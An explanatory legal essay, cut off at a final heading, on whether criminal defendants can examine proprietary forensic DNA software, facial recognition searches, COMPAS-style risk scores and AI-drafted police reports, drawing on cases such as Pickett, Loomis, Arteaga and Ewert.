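The case against Martell Chubbs was the first to set a pattern for these disputes in California. In 2012, prosecutors charged him with murdering a 17-year-old in Long Beach in 1977. His lawyer said that DNA from a vaginal swab was the only evidence against him. One laboratory found that his profile matched the main male profile in the sample, and that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would match it. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, which ran its TrueAllele software and reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence.

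Chubbs argued that he needed the source code to question Perlin about the difference between the two numbers. The trial judge agreed and offered to protect the company with a confidentiality order. Perlin came to court with an encrypted copy, but the prosecutors refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. In the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the dispute depended on one state statute, which lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless secrecy would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

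When California courts apply that statute in civil lawsuits, the owner must first show that a trade secret exists. The opponent must then show specifically that the information is relevant and necessary to the case. Only after that must the owner explain why a protective order would not be enough. The appeal judges sided with the prosecutors because Chubbs had not shown that he needed the code. A specific need is difficult to show when nobody on the defence side has read the code.

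Chubbs's best argument was the size of the gap between the two figures, but it was fairly weak. Cybergenetics (2022) later published match statistics for his data from nine methods, ranging from ten thousand to more than a quintillion. All nine supported a match to Chubbs, so the gap was not a sign of a fault peculiar to TrueAllele. But a jury might well have wanted to know that the choice of method could change the strength of the match by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. No jury heard this, because Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 in exchange for a sentence of seven years and eight months.

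California's courts again ruled against disclosure in *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), a case about a DNA mixture inside a pair of gloves. According to Justia's summary, the Court of Appeal reversed an order to produce the STRmix program, its source code and the internal validation studies of its developer, ESR. The defendant therefore lost access even to the validation studies, which developers usually offer as an alternative to source code.

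### New York City's hidden function

Disclosure went further in New York, where the city's medical examiner had written its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). Prosecutors used FST results in thousands of cases. Although the office was a public body, it resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge refused to block a defence subpoena. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, then examined the program.

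According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, one line of FST's code removed whole loci from the calculation, without telling the user, when certain allele frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Neither the published articles about FST nor its validation materials mentioned this step. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who filed a brief in *Pickett*, wrote that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The news organisation ProPublica later persuaded a court to release the code to the public, and the medical examiner phased FST out.

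FST had been through several validation studies. An article that the New Jersey judges cited suggests the office added the function after one of them. If so, that study tested a different program from the one analysts used on defendants' samples.

### *State v. Pickett* and the courts since

In 2017 two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, and TrueAllele also linked him to the revolver. Perlin testified for two days at a hearing on whether TrueAllele's method was generally accepted. The defence asked for the software's source code before cross-examining him.

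Cybergenetics was willing to show the code on strict terms. The expert would read it on a company computer under video surveillance, take notes only by hand and accept an automatic penalty of $1 million for any breach. Adams, whom Pickett's lawyers had hired, said he needed to run the code and discuss it with specialists in other fields. Perlin replied that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. But reviewers don't read every line, and they can use bug reports, test records and change logs, which Adams also wanted, to decide where to look.

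The appeal judges ordered access to the code and those records under a protective order. They held that a defendant must first show a "particularized need", and told trial judges to consider four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
4. anything else particular to the case.

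Prosecutors had relied on 36 validation studies, seven in peer-reviewed journals. The judges noticed that Perlin had written six of the seven and advised on the other. Upturn, a group that campaigns for fairness in the use of technology, added that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every study. Eighteen courts had already refused to allow independent review of the code, a line of authority the New Jersey judges called a "house of cards". Many of those courts relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which cited two studies without mentioning that Perlin had co-written both.

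*Pickett* applies only to novel software, and it gives the defence access only for a hearing on admissibility. A court that regards TrueAllele as established may never hold such a hearing.

The Markup's *Powerful DNA software used in hundreds of criminal cases faces new scrutiny* (2021) reported that Cybergenetics had counted 20 failed defence attempts to get its code before *Pickett*. In the same month as *Pickett*, a judge in another case held that the company's interest in secrecy could not outweigh the defendant's rights and ordered disclosure under a protective order. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in that case, described the order as the first federal ruling on the issue.

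Other courts did not follow. New York's highest court refused John Wakefield access to the code in 2022. According to the New York Appellate Digest, three concurring judges left open whether a protective order might change the result. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Admissibility* lists trial judges in Georgia and Hawaii who admitted the program's results in November 2024 and July 2025.

According to the National Law Review, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the use of TrueAllele in *United States v. Anderson* in April 2026 and rejected the defence's request for its code because independent testing was enough. The judges had evidence of 42 validation studies, a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and similar ratios from five unaffiliated programs. The defence was also in a weaker position than Pickett's because, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA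 Evidence is Reliable*, Anderson's lawyers acknowledged that Cybergenetics had already let defence experts review the code. The Third Circuit covers New Jersey, so a defendant there may now have a better chance of seeing the code in state court than in federal court.

### Facial recognition and the missing search

Prosecutors who want a jury to hear a DNA likelihood ratio have to tell the defence about it, but police mostly use facial recognition earlier in a case, to find a suspect. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns a ranked list of similar faces from a database. The officer may then show one of those faces to a witness. If the witness recognises it, prosecutors can call the witness without ever mentioning the search.

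Prosecutors usually argue that the software only produced a lead and so is not evidence. But a facial recognition search finds people who look like the culprit, and a witness could easily mistake an innocent lookalike for the culprit. The defence needs to know about the search to argue that this happened.

Francisco Arteaga knew that police had used facial recognition software in his case. They identified him as the main suspect in a 2019 armed robbery of a phone shop in Hudson County, New Jersey, after the software matched his mugshot with grainy surveillance footage. Arteaga, from Queens in New York City, said he had never been to New Jersey, and police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). In May 2022, a trial judge denied his request for details of the technology. He appealed before trial, according to LexBlog's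 *eDiscovery implications of facial recognition technology* (2024). The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed the judge's order in *State v. Arteaga* (2023).

Arteaga had asked for thirteen items, and the appeal judges granted all of them. The prosecutors had to disclose the software's name, maker and version, its source code, the facial features it measured, its error rates and its results in government tests. They also had to produce the original picture used in the search, every edited copy of it, the matching photograph with its rank or score, and the list of other candidates. The remaining items covered the database, the analyst's report and notes, and the analyst's training. The edited copies matter because an analyst can alter a poor picture before searching, and the candidate list matters because it may contain the person who committed the crime.

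Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the effect of that order in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). The police were investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded two blocks away, recognised a man called "Fat Daddy" and gave the police his Instagram name. An officer ran the man's profile photograph through a facial recognition system, then showed the informant a mugshot of Tybear Miles, whom the informant identified as Fat Daddy. Nobody identified Miles as the gunman.

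The trial judge had ordered the same thirteen items as in *Arteaga*. The Supreme Court rejected using them as a checklist. Prosecutors had to identify the tools they used, give basic information such as the maker, version, known error rates and operator, and disclose how they used the tools, including the probe and the matches. The judges thought this would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. They reversed the part of the order covering the source code and other proprietary information, because nobody had yet shown a particular need for it. Miles's lawyer had told them he did not know whether the code would help.

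That order seems right. The basic records had already proved useful, showing that Miles ranked only eighth out of ten candidates in one of two searches. They also raised a new problem, because the state police found no record of any request in his case, and the public defender said it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the ruling as requiring disclosure of any use of facial recognition, but the holding is tied to the facts of the case. Disclosure also depends on police keeping a record of the search. If an officer had not mentioned the search in a report about Miles, the defence might never have known to ask.

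### The case against a trade-secret privilege

Rebecca Wexler, an American law professor, argues that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence, such as a client's conversation with their lawyer. Wexler thinks trade secrets do not need this protection, because a judge can order the defence to keep them confidential. Judges can already refuse speculative requests under the ordinary disclosure rules, so the privilege makes a difference mainly when a defendant has a good reason to see the information.

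Tashea, in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, uses Chubbs's case to argue for the same conclusion. The *Pickett* judges came close to agreeing when they wrote that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information and was never meant to keep relevant information from the parties to a prosecution. But they did not abolish the privilege, and a defendant in New Jersey still has to show a need for access.

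The companies respond that their code could leak to competitors. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and prosecutors in Chubbs's case predicted that disclosure would be "financially devastating" for Perlin's company. An expert who reads the code for the defence might later work for a competitor. However, Pickett's lawyers had proposed to exclude anyone with an interest in competing software, and a court can punish a breach of confidentiality. STRmix remains one of the two most widely used programs years after courts ordered its developers to show their code, which is some evidence that disclosure need not be commercially devastating.

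Abolishing the privilege would not help every defendant. The prosecutors in the Ohio Cybercheck cases said they did not have the algorithms, and a company can refuse to provide them. If it does, abolition would help only if the judge were willing to exclude the results, as the trial judge in Chubbs's case was.

### Would reading the code find anything?

The companies also argue that a program's performance matters more than its source code. Cybergenetics' *Access to TrueAllele Software by Legal Teams* recommends testing the software on DNA data, and its *TrueAllele Source Code Access* allows legal teams to run the program on the data in their case. This is more access than Cybergenetics offered in Chubbs's case, where it offered to do extra tests itself but would not supply a working copy, which then cost $60,000. Legal teams may also ask to see the source code if they sign a confidentiality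 agreement.

The errors people have found partly support each side. FST is the clearest example in favour of reading the code, because the program had passed its validation studies but did not do what its published descriptions said. A brief in *Pickett* gave another example, from an earlier New Jersey case. The defence in that case had obtained the code of the Alcotest breathalyser, and the review found two errors that affected how prosecutors had used its results.

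Accounts differ on whether code review or testing first revealed the errors in STRmix. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error had affected 60 criminal cases. Heimdahl and Matthews said that 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios, and that nobody had found the errors until independent experts examined the code. The *Pickett* judges said much the same near the start of their opinion, but later accepted the prosecution's point that testing had first revealed the errors. STRmix (2021) published a list of corrections to the briefs soon after the ruling. Adams, however, said that his own review in 2015 had found problems in STRmix that he could not have learned about otherwise. The error behind the 60 cases had been in the program since 2012, so ordinary testing took nearly three years to catch it.

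Testing also cannot directly verify the largest likelihood ratios. A false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 comparisons, is good evidence that a program rarely implicates the wrong person, but it does not show whether a ratio of 1.62 quintillion should have been a billion. If a program is well calibrated, at most one non-contributor in a million should get a ratio of a million or more. A laboratory could check this with enough samples, but nobody can prepare a quintillion samples. Past a certain point the figure rests on the model, so the defence has to be able to question it.

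An expert with the laboratory's data could check a result without access to trade secrets by running the data through an open-source program. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, reports that one such program, EuroForMix, usually gave results within a factor of ten of STRmix's on mixtures. But agreement is less reassuring if the two programs share an assumption, such as the number of people in the sample.

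Neither reading the code nor running the program would have been enough in all of these cases. Reading the code would not have shown how much the result for the plastic bag depended on the threshold, which somebody discovered by rerunning the program. Running FST on a few samples might not have revealed that it was leaving out loci. In most cases the sensible first request is for a working copy of the version that the laboratory used, its settings, and the records of known bugs and changes. Disclosing these reveals much less of a company's confidential information than disclosing its code. If the results then differ from what the published method predicts, the defence has the particular need for the code that Chubbs could not show.

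## How can a defendant challenge a risk score at bail or sentencing?

A risk score forecasts what a defendant will do, unlike DNA software, which assesses evidence about a past event. At bail and sentencing hearings, defendants don't have the admissibility check in Rule 702 and mostly lack the right to confront witnesses, so they have had to rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In the leading American cases, due process has given them a right to see the score and correct the facts behind it, but not to see how secret software calculates the score from those facts.

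### How past cases become a score

Developers build a risk tool from the records of people whose later history they know. They look for facts that were more common among those who reoffended, such as an early first arrest, and give each fact a weight. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal critique of risk scores at sentencing, calls the result an equation that ranks offenders by level of risk. The records usually show arrests rather than crimes, so people from heavily policed neighbourhoods can look more dangerous than they are.

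COMPAS, the tool in the best-known American case, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It gives three scores from one to ten, for risk before trial, risk of any new offence and risk of a violent one. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the scores depend largely on criminal history and make limited use of factors that can change, such as drug use and criminal associates.

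Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, says the tool is not AI because it does not learn or change over time. That label matters less to a defendant than whether anyone can explain the score. *How do you cross-examine an algorithm?*, a feature in the Canadian legal magazine National, quotes Tim Brennan, who designed COMPAS, as saying that "you should be able to explain why a person got the score". He thinks a random forest, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, predicts well, but that nobody could explain its scores to a judge.

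### What "high risk" says about one person

In an invented example, a court uses a tool on 1,000 people, of whom 200 will reoffend. The tool flags 60% of those 200 as high risk, and wrongly flags 30% of the other 800.

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 560 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only a third of the people flagged as high risk reoffend, compared with a fifth of the whole group and an eighth of those without a flag. The flag is therefore informative, but a judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" is wrong about two out of three flagged people.

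The meaning of the flag also depends on the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends:

share of flagged people who reoffend = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Of the people the tool flags, 33% reoffend (0.12 ÷ 0.36). In a county where only 100 people in 1,000 reoffend, the same tool with the same error rates would flag 60 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900. The share of flagged people who reoffend would fall to 18%, so a defendant has good reason to ask whether anyone has tested the tool on local people.

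Base rates also explain part of a long argument about race. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), accused COMPAS of bias against black people. It analysed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS had wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, and white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. COMPAS's developer disputed this, and National reports that some later independent studies found the results overblown.

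Suppose a tool catches 60% of reoffenders in two groups of 1,000, and half of the people it flags in each group reoffend. If 400 people in the first group reoffend, it wrongly flags 240 of the other 600, or 40%. If 200 in the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags 120 of the other 800, or 15%. Flags are equally accurate in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first. When reoffending rates differ, an imperfect tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each group cannot equalise both the accuracy of its flags and the rate at which it wrongly flags people, so somebody has to choose between them. With a commercial product, the company may make that choice without the defendant or the judge knowing.

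These figures don't show which of the 360 flagged people will reoffend. Wisconsin's corrections department says a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten.

### Sentencing on secret information

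In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence that a judge had based partly on information from people the defendant could neither confront nor cross-examine. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a judge choosing a sentence needs a fuller picture of a person than trial rules allow. But the judge in that case had described the information in open court, and the defence had not disputed it.

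In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court limited judges' use of secret information at sentencing. A jury had recommended a life sentence for Gardner, who had killed his wife. The judge then read a presentence report, which officials prepare to give background for sentencing, and sentenced him to death. Neither side's lawyers had seen the confidential part of the report. Justice John Paul Stevens concluded that the sentence violated due process because it was based on information Gardner had "no opportunity to deny or explain". Florida argued that judges could be trusted to use secret information responsibly. Stevens replied that debate between adversaries is often essential to finding the truth.

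*Gardner* gives defendants limited support for challenging risk-scoring software. Only two other justices joined Stevens's opinion, which concerned the death penalty and gave the defendant a chance to respond to information but no right to question whoever supplied it. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences, but left open whether someone who can read a score, but not the formula behind it, has a real opportunity to deny or explain it.

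### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge take the other charges into account.

Loomis's presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three measures. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

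Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert testified that the judge could not know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even which state those people came from. The judge answered that the score had only corroborated his findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

On appeal, Loomis made three due-process arguments, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of them.

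Loomis first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The justices distinguished *Gardner* because he and the judge had seen the same assessment. It listed 21 questions with his answers, including how many times police had arrested him, so he could correct mistakes and argue that other facts made the score misleading. The justices did not consider whether COMPAS would pass the *Daubert* test, which doesn't apply at sentencing.

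They did look at validation studies, which were mixed. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 California review found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending by that state's prisoners. But a 2010 study there scored its general scale at 0.70, the conventional standard, and its violence scale below that. On this measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The invented tool above would score 0.65. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own.

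Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence because the tool describes groups. The justices agreed that it describes groups but thought a score could help a judge reach an individual sentence if other factors supported the result. They acknowledged that there might be a due-process problem if the score alone decided the sentence.

Loomis's third argument concerned sex. He thought COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its claim because the method was secret. The justices held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on his sex. He had not brought a separate equal-protection claim.

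The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk people from prison, deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. They must also explain what else supports the sentence. In practice, the permitted and prohibited uses overlap, because when a defendant is eligible for probation, a judge who finds that he cannot be supervised safely has usually decided to imprison him.

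Presentence reports that contain a COMPAS assessment must now state these limits and give five written cautions:

- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
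- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, no study has checked it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- The developer made COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The justices expected officials to revise the list as new research appeared. COMPAS's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

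Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack feared that the majority had blurred the difference between considering a score, which is lawful, and relying on one, which is not. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, yet they refused a brief from the company that made it. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

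### Can a written warning replace access?

A warning about a risk score has some value, because it covers every defendant, including those who cannot afford an expert, and gives lawyers something official to cite. But the warning is the same whether the score is accurate or badly wrong, so a judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders does not know whether to treat an eight as a seven or a four.

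Access to the program could reveal mistakes in a defendant's own score that a general warning cannot. Loomis's assessment recorded twelve earlier arrests. If the true number had been eight, he could have corrected it, but he could not have worked out how much his score should fall unless someone ran the program again.

Access to the score's weights would also show whether a judge was counting the same facts twice. The judge in Loomis's case cited his criminal history, then treated the high score as support for that assessment, even though the score depends largely on criminal history. Without the weights, Loomis could not show how much of the score came from the history the judge had already considered.

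Disclosing the formula would not have shown whether Loomis would reoffend, and it might not have changed his sentence, but it would have let him ask which facts drove the score and whether those facts should count in punishing him. The cautions could not have helped him, because the trial judge had not known about them. The justices upheld the sentence after accepting the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. A defendant can hardly disprove such an assurance, and a judge who gives it afterward may not know how the score affected his own decision.

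### Item scores in Kansas and a duty to test in Canada

In the Kansas Court of Appeals case *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the defendant came closer to seeing how his score was calculated. Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat. A tool called the LSI-R rated him a high-risk, high-needs candidate for probation, which allowed the judge to order stricter supervision. His lawyer pointed out that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked for the completed assessment. Officials gave him the cover page, which showed only totals for general areas.

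The appeal judges vacated the sentence and ordered that Walls be given access to all the questions and answers and the number assigned to each. They relied on a state statute about presentence reports and, separately, on due process. Kansas law allowed the stricter supervision only if the LSI-R put Walls at moderate risk or above, so the trial judge could not claim the score was irrelevant. With the item scores, Walls could see which answers had made him "high risk" and dispute them. Loomis had the questions and answers but could not see how much each answer counted toward his score.

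*Walls* does not settle whether a defendant can overcome a trade secrecy claim. Walls's lawyer did not request proprietary material, and the judges excluded it from their order. The decision is also unpublished, which limits its force as precedent.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered who has to find out whether a risk tool works, a question neither American defendant could force a court to answer. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. Prison officials had used five tools, which measured psychopathy or the risk of reoffending, in decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole. Developers had tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous. Ewert's expert thought cultural bias was likely but could not say whether its effect was trivial or profound.

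A lower appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results. Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that he did not have to prove this. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these tools, and it had to do that research to keep using them for Indigenous prisoners. The government had defended the tools as more objective than clinical judgment. Justice Richard Wagner answered that if the tools' value came from scientific validation, there was all the more reason to require that validation.

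Ewert won only a declaration that the service had breached the statute. His constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, and the service had never gathered any. Even so, the statute moved the burden from a prisoner with no data to the agency that held the data. The Wisconsin justices had dealt with a similar gap, the lack of a local study, by telling judges about it.

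### New rulings and state laws

A 2026 Arizona case casts doubt on whether disclosure is enough, although it concerned a video and not a risk score. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes how a victim's family showed the sentencing judge an AI recreation of the dead man forgiving his killer, in words his sister had imagined. The judge knew the video was artificial but treated the forgiveness as genuine, and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years for manslaughter.

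In *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence even though the defence had not objected at sentencing. It held that the video recreation of the victim was too unreliable because it presented the sister's words as the victim's own, and that disclosing that it was artificial did not fix this. The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but it was enough that the trial judge had relied on it and that this made the hearing unfair.

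A defendant could argue, by analogy with the Arizona case, that a warning does not fix an unreliable score, or that a high-risk label presents a group's record as a fact about one person. The analogy is imperfect because a validated score has evidence behind it and the victim's speech had none. But the Arizona judges asked whether the material was reliable enough to use at all, a question *Loomis* largely left to the sentencing judge.

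State legislatures have mostly addressed whether judges should use risk scores rather than what defendants may see. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and Washington required the same when a report was available. The Code of Virginia's broader *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers any machine-based system that analyses data and generates predictions, so a company could not easily avoid it by denying that its product is AI. The law requires a human to make every decision about bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole, and it leaves any use of the tool's recommendation open to "any challenge or objection permitted by law".

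That last phrase preserves existing objections without creating a right to the formula, the data or a validation study. WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, worried about bias and a lack of transparency in these tools. According to VPAP's *Artificial intelligence-based tool; definition, use of tool* (2025), the version the House first passed would have barred officials from basing a decision solely on an AI recommendation. The enacted law has no such limit, so a judge who approves every recommendation appears to comply.

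Another Virginia bill would require police reports to disclose the use of certain AI in an investigation, and would also require disclosure of its use after arrest. PolicyRisk's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tools; covered artificial intelligence, disclosure of use* lists the bill as still in committee. The bill would help defendants who do not know that software was used in their case, but notice alone would not let them recalculate a score.

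Virginia's law at least covers bail, where *Loomis* offers little help. The defendant in that case challenged only the use of COMPAS at sentencing, and the written cautions the court required belong in presentence reports, which officials normally prepare long after the bail hearing. At a bail hearing, a defence lawyer can still ask for the answers the tool used and for the proportion of local people with the same score who missed court or were arrested. If nobody can supply that proportion, the judge has no good basis for treating the score as a probability.

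### Are judges better off without scores?

Judges made predictions long before they had software, and a defendant cannot inspect a judge's intuition. The Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that decisions about treatment and supervision often depended on instinct or habit. A woman who had survived domestic violence told National that she welcomed computerized assessments because her husband's charm had swayed officials. Scores can also keep people out of prison by identifying low-risk offenders who might become worse through contact with more dangerous prisoners.

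A fixed tool gives the same score to the same answers, and researchers can compare thousands of its predictions with what happened. That is why ProPublica's reporters could analyse COMPAS, while nobody could do the same for a judge who never wrote down a prediction.

But a consistent tool also repeats any mistake in every case it affects. In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned against sentencing people on characteristics such as education or neighbourhood. Unlike a previous conviction, these are not things a court should punish anyone for. An audit helps a defendant only if someone has done it on the right population and the judge will consider the result.

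A secret formula gives a court no gain in accuracy if a published one predicts as well. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. One study does not settle whether simple models always match commercial ones, and using sex and age would still be controversial. But a defendant could check a four-factor score by hand during a bail hearing, and researchers could audit it just as easily.

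## What is lost when AI writes police reports or summarises evidence?

A risk score is presented in court as a risk score, but a police report drafted by software may look exactly like one an officer wrote. A summary of an interview may give no indication of what it leaves out. The opposing side may have no record of how a witness's words became the finished text.

### Why the first account matters

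A lawyer cross-examining an eyewitness or a police officer usually starts with what that person said soon after the event. If the story has changed, the lawyer asks why. A detail missing from the first account may have come from a later conversation or a news report. It can be just as revealing if the witness expressed a doubt at first but no longer does at trial.

In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson describes the police report as often the only official record of an incident, one that influences charges, detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. More than 95% of cases end in pleas rather than trials, he notes in an article for general readers, so nobody may ever check the report against the recording.

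### From body camera to signed report

The best-documented tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. It runs on a variant of ChatGPT and uses only the audio of a recording, not the pictures. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The officer stops recording. The audio uploads automatically, and speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript.
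2. Five minutes later the officer can choose one or more recordings, enter the type of incident, the level of charge and whether there was an arrest, and pick a length between about 200 and 800 words.
3. The program suggests details that the officer might add. The officer can type or dictate notes, which the program works into the text.
4. The program writes the narrative, by default in the first person, as if the officer were speaking. Where the audio lacked something, it leaves a bracketed placeholder.
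5. The officer corrects the draft, fills in the placeholders and types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection and that they are willing to testify to it.
6. The officer copies the text into the department's records or submits it to a supervisor.

Most of the safeguards are settings that a department can change. By default the program doesn't draft reports on felonies or arrests, but a department can lift that block. The department can also make the program insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting. Another setting requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, although moving words around counts as a change. An officer can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before signing anything.

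Absurd mistakes in AI-written police reports are the least dangerous because they are easy to notice. In Heber City, Utah, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing on a television during a police call, and the software wrote a report in which the officer turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) contrasts this with a report in which a suspect reaches "into" his waistband when he only reached "toward" it. A tired officer could easily sign the second report without noticing the error.

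For most of the time Draft One has been in use, the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the browser window. In December 2025, according to Axon's guide, the company added a setting that saves the draft. It is off by default and saves only the first version, before any editing. The program doesn't store the notes the officer typed or dictated, only the fact that there were some. So if a sentence in a saved draft has no basis in the recording, a lawyer still can't tell whether it came from the officer's memory or from the software.

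### Two missing words

Suppose a woman who saw a stabbing tells an officer on camera, "I think it was the one in the red jacket," and adds that it was dark. The AI drafts the sentence "The witness stated that the man in the red jacket had the knife." The officer remembers her pointing someone out and leaves the sentence unchanged. Eight months later the woman testifies without hesitation that the man in the red jacket had the knife.

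If the defence has the recording, its lawyer can play it and ask her why she has become more certain. If it also has the first draft, the lawyer can show the officer that the software removed the doubt and that the officer signed the report without restoring it. The lawyer might then ask for other drafts, to see whether the software often turns uncertain statements into certain ones.

An AI-drafted police report might turn a witness's "I think it was him" into a firm identification. If the AI's draft was not kept, the officer can only guess whether the AI left out "I think" or the words were cut in editing. If the recording is also missing, the report seems to corroborate the witness's testimony, although it is only a less careful version of what she said. And if the defendant pleads guilty because of the report, nobody asks the witness how sure she was.

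Officers who write reports without AI drop these words too, but they listened to the witness and made a choice that a lawyer can ask them about.

### The deleted drafts

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation published an investigation based on police reports, emails, policies and Axon's manuals. It found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the software had written. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that the company left drafts unsaved "by design", because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

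EFF also found that some departments could not tell which of their reports the software had drafted. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a few months, because its reports carried a disclosure that staff could search for. A defence lawyer who has found one error needs such a list to check whether it recurs. Axon's current guide describes a department-wide usage report, which addresses part of EFF's complaint.

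In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One mirrors existing practice, in which departments save and disclose only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for the report's contents. An Axon employee compared the program to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a document.

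The comparison fairly describes past practice, but Draft One adds text that no person wrote. When an officer deletes a sentence of their own, a lawyer can question the person who wrote both versions, but American courts do not treat a program as a witness.

Some prosecutors have acted before the law is settled. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative written with AI help. The office wrote in its memo that it did not fear new technology and hoped to be able to rely on such reports in the near future. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use these tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

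### How good are the reports?

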